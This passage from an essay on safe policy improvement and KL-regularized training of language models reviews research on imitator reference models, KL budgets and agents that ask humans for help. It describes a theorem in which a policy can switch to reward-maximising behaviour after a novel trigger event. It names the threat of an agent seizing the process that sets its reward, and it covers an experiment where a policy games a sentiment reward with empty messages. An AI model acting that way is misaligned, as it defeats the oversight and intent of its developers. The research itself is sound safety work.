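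The baseline is most likely to be unreliable on rare prompts. In the classical setting, the baseline collected the data, so if an action has only four records in some situation, the baseline has taken it there only four times, and the evidence that the baseline performs well comes from other situations.

### Which model is the baseline?

A raw pretrained model is the weakest candidate for a baseline because nobody chose its behaviour. A supervised model is better because it imitates answers written by people the developers selected. But the developers' trust in those people doesn't fully carry over to the model, which only approximates them.

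An earlier release is the baseline most like a hospital's existing policy, because many users have already tried it. But its record covers only the requests people sent to a system with its abilities. If developers use each release as the baseline for the next, the tolerated losses can also add up. Ten releases that each lose at most 0.02 can lose 0.2 in total.

A model trained to imitate experts can fail on unfamiliar inputs by making overconfident predictions. In *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022) trained networks to imitate experts at simulated robot tasks, such as opening a door with a robot hand. Each network predicted an average action and a variance. The variance should have been larger on inputs far from the demonstrations, but it collapsed to almost zero there.

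The KL penalty for moving the average action by a given amount is proportional to 1/variance. If the imitator's standard deviation falls from 0.5 to 0.05 away from the data, the penalty for the same correction rises a hundredfold. The penalty then constrains the policy most where the imitator is least reliable. A minimum variance would limit the penalty, but the penalty would still pull the policy towards bad predictions. Rudner and colleagues got much better results with an imitator whose variance grows away from the data. Bad predictions would affect SPIBB even more, because it copies them outright.

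### Close to the imitator, far from the people

*RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) studies the opposite fault, in which an imitator of trusted people assigns too much probability to actions those people would not take. Here the trusted people are the baseline and the imitator is the reference model.

KL divergence doesn't satisfy the triangle inequality, so a policy can be close to the imitator, and the imitator close to the people, while the policy is infinitely far from the people. Suppose the people never insult a user and the imitator does so 1% of the time. The KL from the people to the imitator is log(1/0.99), or about 0.01. If a policy copies the imitator, the KL from the policy to the imitator is zero, but the KL from the policy to the people is infinite, because the policy sometimes insults users and the people never do. Even for a policy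 that always insults users, the KL to the imitator is only log(100), or about 4.6.

Training a model to imitate people reduces the KL divergence from their behaviour to the model's. This divergence heavily penalises the model for missing something the people do, but barely penalises it for giving a little probability to something they don't do.

### Waiting for something new

The main theorem concerns an ideal imitator that uses Solomonoff induction. This method considers every computable explanation of the people's behaviour so far and gives each one a prior weight of 2 to the power of minus its length in bits. Write K for the length of the shortest program that computes something. Let U be the reward to maximise, E an event that has just happened for the first time, h the history so far, and ξ(h) the probability that the imitator gave that history. For any target v below the best achievable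 value, some policy is worth more than v and satisfies

KL(π ‖ imitator) < K(U) + K(E) + K(v · ξ(h)) + d bits,

where d is a small constant. (The printed theorem divides the right-hand side by log 2, but the proof supports this version in bits.) The third term is there because the program needs that number to know when its search for a good policy has succeeded.

The proof takes any program that predicts the people and builds a second one from it. The second program makes the same predictions until E happens, then searches for a policy worth more than v and predicts that the people will follow it. The extra code takes at most Δ bits, where Δ is the right-hand side of the bound, so the second program starts with at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of the first. Data from before E cannot change this ratio, because both programs predict it equally well. When E happens, the imitator therefore still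 places at least that share of its weight on the prediction that people will now maximise U. A policy that maximises U has a log-ratio of at most Δ bits.

If Δ is 20 bits, the imitator gives the reward-seeking behaviour a weight of about one in a million. Switching to that behaviour adds at most 13.9 nats of KL divergence in total, however long the policy keeps running. The policy can also imitate the people without adding any KL divergence until a suitable event occurs.

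More training data hardly helps, because it rules out only the events that have already happened. Simple new ones keep occurring, such as reaching a round-numbered time step. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet occurred grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

The theorem shows that such a policy exists, but not that training will find it. The paper assumes that near-maximal reward is dangerous and cites earlier theoretical work to support this. The main danger it describes is an agent that gets the highest reward by taking control of the process that sets the reward.

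Other distances can be worse than KL. Under a limit on total variation distance, only the actions with the highest estimated value become more probable, even if the reference model perfectly imitates the people. A finite KL at least keeps an action's probability at zero if the reference model never takes it. Soft-SPIBB also adds up absolute changes in probability, so its protection against a response the baseline never gives depends on the error bound being large.

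Copying the imitator in new situations would prevent the failure the theorem describes, because the bad behaviour would keep its one-in-a-million weight and not be amplified. The theorem is therefore a stronger objection to a KL budget than to safe policy improvement, as long as the system can recognise that a situation is new. Recognising this could be difficult if the trigger is as unremarkable as the ten-millionth time step.

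### A teacher who says nothing

Cohen and colleagues looked for a similar effect in Mixtral 8x7B, an older open base model. They used reinforcement learning to train a policy that played a teacher in a 256-token conversation. Mixtral generated the student's lines and was also the reference model. After each student reply, a small sentiment model scored how positive the reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and the teacher received that score as its reward.

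A fixed penalty per token either stopped the policy from learning at all or had no effect once the policy found a high-reward strategy. The researchers therefore built a policy with a strict KL budget for the whole conversation. They ran three experiments with a budget of 20 nats and four with 10 nats, and discarded one of the 10-nat experiments because its policy had learned much less than the others.

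The trained teacher mostly sent empty messages. The student tended to send empty replies, which counted as neutral and earned a reward of 0.5. Short exchanges also left room for more rewards, and with a budget of 20 nats, the teacher switched from double to single line spacing to fit more in. The first few empty messages used most of the budget. Mixtral then assigned a high probability to more of them, so continuing used very little.

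In pairwise comparisons of transcripts, GPT-3.5 Turbo chose the untrained model over the 10-nat policies 84.7% of the time and over the 20-nat policies 88.7% of the time. It chose the 10-nat policies over the 20-nat ones 82.3% of the time.

Doubling the conversation length to 512 tokens with the same total KL budget halved the average KL per token. Empty replies were about as frequent as before with a budget of 10 nats, and more frequent with 20. A small KL per token therefore gives little assurance that the model will avoid empty replies in a long conversation.

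A KL of 10 corresponds to a factor of about 22,000 in probability. Cohen and colleagues find it implausible that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly ignores remarks like "I didn't want to bother you", so the policy was probably much further from real teachers than from Mixtral.

This is good evidence that a policy can use up its budget early and then follow a simple pattern, but it is weaker evidence for the theorem. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that optimality isn't what made silence simple, so the experiment doesn't test whether reward-maximising policies have short descriptions. Base models also tend to continue any pattern already in the text, so silence would use little of the budget regardless of what they had inferred about teachers. The theorem itself is limited because, as the paper states, nobody trains language models by Solomonoff induction.

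### Imitators that ask for help

The proposed remedy is to use a different reference model, the imitator described in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021). It keeps a set of plausible models of the person it imitates, and gives each action the lowest probability that any of these models gives it. The remaining probability is the chance that it asks the person what to do.

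Suppose one model gives actions A, B and C probabilities of 0.9, 0.1 and 0, and another gives them 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The imitator takes A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.1, never takes C, and asks the remaining 30% of the time. Averaging the two models equally would give C a probability of 0.05, which reinforcement learning could amplify.

If the true model is in the set, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the person does. Any policy within a given KL divergence of this imitator is therefore at least as close to the person, which an ordinary imitator does not guarantee. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues describe the change as replacing "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "Don't do anything I mightn't do".

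The set contains each model whose current weight is at least α times the total weight of all models at least as probable. If the true model starts with weight w, it stays in the set forever with probability at least 1 − α/w. The chance of asking also fades. Cubed and added up over all time, it comes to at most

(number of actions) · (24/w + 12) / α³.

With two actions, w = 0.01 and α = 0.0001, the true model stays in the set with 99% probability, but the limit on asking is about 5 × 10¹⁵, so the imitator could ask at every step for quadrillions of steps without exceeding it.

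The imitator did much better in a toy example, where it had about half a million candidate models of a travel agent who recommends restaurants to three fussy clients. Over 32,768 steps, about 12,000 of which called for a recommendation, it asked 487 times on average, and no client quit in 20 runs.

The theory assumes that the true model is among the candidates, and the exact method needs far too much computation for a language model. An ensemble might approximate it, but Cohen, Bengio and colleagues are reluctant to rely on one where mistakes could be catastrophic. The system won't ask for help if every member of the ensemble makes the same mistake. Long responses are also a problem, because with a 1% chance of asking for help at each token, 87% of 200-token responses would be interrupted at least once. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues also concede that staying close to human behaviour could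 limit a superhuman system.

An agent can also ask for help while trying to outperform its mentor. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that takes enough of its most probable models of the world to cover, say, 95% of its belief, then chooses the policy with the highest worst-case reward across those models. It usually defers to the mentor when the mentor seems likely to do much better.

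In the long run, this agent does at least as well as the mentor and almost stops asking for help. If it is pessimistic enough, it is also unlikely to be the first to cause any event from a broad class. The proof uses the same idea as the 2024 theorem, with the opposite effect. For any event that has never happened, the agent considers a world identical to the real one except that all rewards after the event are zero. No data from before the event can rule this world out, so the agent avoids the event or defers to the mentor.

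The agent must be extremely pessimistic. Suppose the alternative world takes 20 extra bits to describe and the true model starts with 1% of the agent's belief. To be 99% sure of avoiding the event, the agent's models must cover all but about one ten-billionth of its belief.

**Asking when an input is unfamiliar.** In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) prove, without using Bayesian methods, that an agent that asks for help less and less often is, in general, almost certain to cause a catastrophe eventually, even if its mentor never would. This is because the inputs can fall into so many unrelated groups that the agent has to guess in most of them.

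The problem becomes solvable if the mentor's policy comes from a learnable class and similar inputs call for similar actions. The agent follows a learned policy, but asks the mentor when no earlier question about a similar input supports the action it is about to take. As the run gets longer, its total extra risk of catastrophe compared with the mentor's approaches zero, and so does the rate at which it asks. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) extends this to earning high reward in environments where some mistakes are permanent.

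The rate of asking falls very slowly when inputs have many features. In the 2025 version, an agent that runs for T steps asks on a fraction of about T^(−1/(2n+2)) of them, where n is the number of features. Ignoring constants, that is 53% with 10 features and a million steps, and reaching 1% would take 10⁴⁴ steps. Language models represent text with thousands of features, so the rate would fall even more slowly for them.

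### Copy, refuse or ask?

The best fallback depends on how often the baseline is right and how bad its mistakes are. Suppose a good answer is worth 1, a refusal is worth 0, and a harmful answer is worth −10. Asking a person always leads to a good answer, but the value drops by 0.3 to 0.7. If the baseline's answer is good with probability q and harmful otherwise, copying it is worth q − 10(1 − q). Copying is better than refusing when q is above 0.91, and better than asking when q is above 0.97. The system should therefore ask a person on doubtful prompts and refuse only if nobody is available.

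Copying the baseline is the only fallback the SPIBB theorem covers. Refusing a request that the baseline would have answered also departs from it, so refusal needs as much evidence as any other change. Refusals are similar to one another, so evidence about them may carry over between prompts better than evidence about other answers. But refusing to explain how to treat an overdose can do serious harm, and an agent halfway through moving a company's database can't always stop safely.

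Asking people for help takes a lot of labor at scale. If a service received a million requests a day and passed 1% of them to people for five minutes each, it would need about 100 people working eight-hour shifts. Those people would also have to know the right answers, because the guarantees only promise results close to the mentor's. Plaut, Zhu and Russell suggest that if no mentor exists who is almost always safe, it may be better to avoid the application altogether.

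### Separate constraints for safety

A fallback only has to be acceptable, and developers can define what is acceptable separately from the reward. *Multi-Objective SPIBB* (Satija, Pineau and colleagues, 2021) extends Soft-SPIBB to several rewards. The user gives each reward a weight, and the algorithm maximises the weighted sum within Soft-SPIBB's budget. As in the repaired Soft-SPIBB, the new policy must also look at least as good as the baseline in every state, but on each reward separately. A similar limit on the loss then holds for each reward. Adding rewards requires little extra data, because the error bound grows only with the square root of the logarithm of their number.

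For a language model, the rewards could be helpfulness and harmlessness. If response B scores 1 point higher than response A on helpfulness but 0.3 points lower on harmlessness, a policy trained on the sum would always choose B. With a separate constraint on each reward and only these two responses, the policy can't choose B more often than the baseline does.

Satija and colleagues tested this on 100 random grids where an agent had to reach a goal while avoiding pits. Optimising only the weighted sum of these two objectives often made the agent worse than the baseline on one of them, however much data it had. The constrained method kept the rate of such failures below the permitted 10%.

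Another experiment used records of 20,954 intensive-care patients with sepsis, with one reward for survival and another that penalised treatments seen fewer than 10 times. With all the weight on survival, ordinary optimisation raised the estimated survival score from the doctors' 65 to 98, but it also raised the penalty for rare treatments from 14 to 28. The constrained policy had a survival score of 66 and a penalty of 13. These scores are estimates from old records, and which policy is better depends on whether the estimate of 98 is accurate.

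Banning rare actions outright can make a policy worse. When Satija and colleagues deleted every treatment with fewer than 100 examples in a given state, the survival-only policy's estimated score fell to 11. Penalising those treatments through a separate reward gave a score of 87.

The method can also enforce an absolute standard. If the baseline answers safely 97% of the time, the estimated improvement is 2 percentage points and the margin of error is 1 point, the method can guarantee 98%. If the developers require 99%, it returns "no solution found".

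These constraints keep training from adding much new harm, but they don't repair a baseline that already answers a rare prompt badly. Repairing it takes more evidence about the prompt, which developers can collect by asking people during training. In the two-prompt example, if rewards lie between 0 and 1 and B's estimated lead stays at 1, nine observations of each response are enough to justify moving to B, so the developers would need 14 more labels. If the lead were 0.2, they would need about 440 observations in total.
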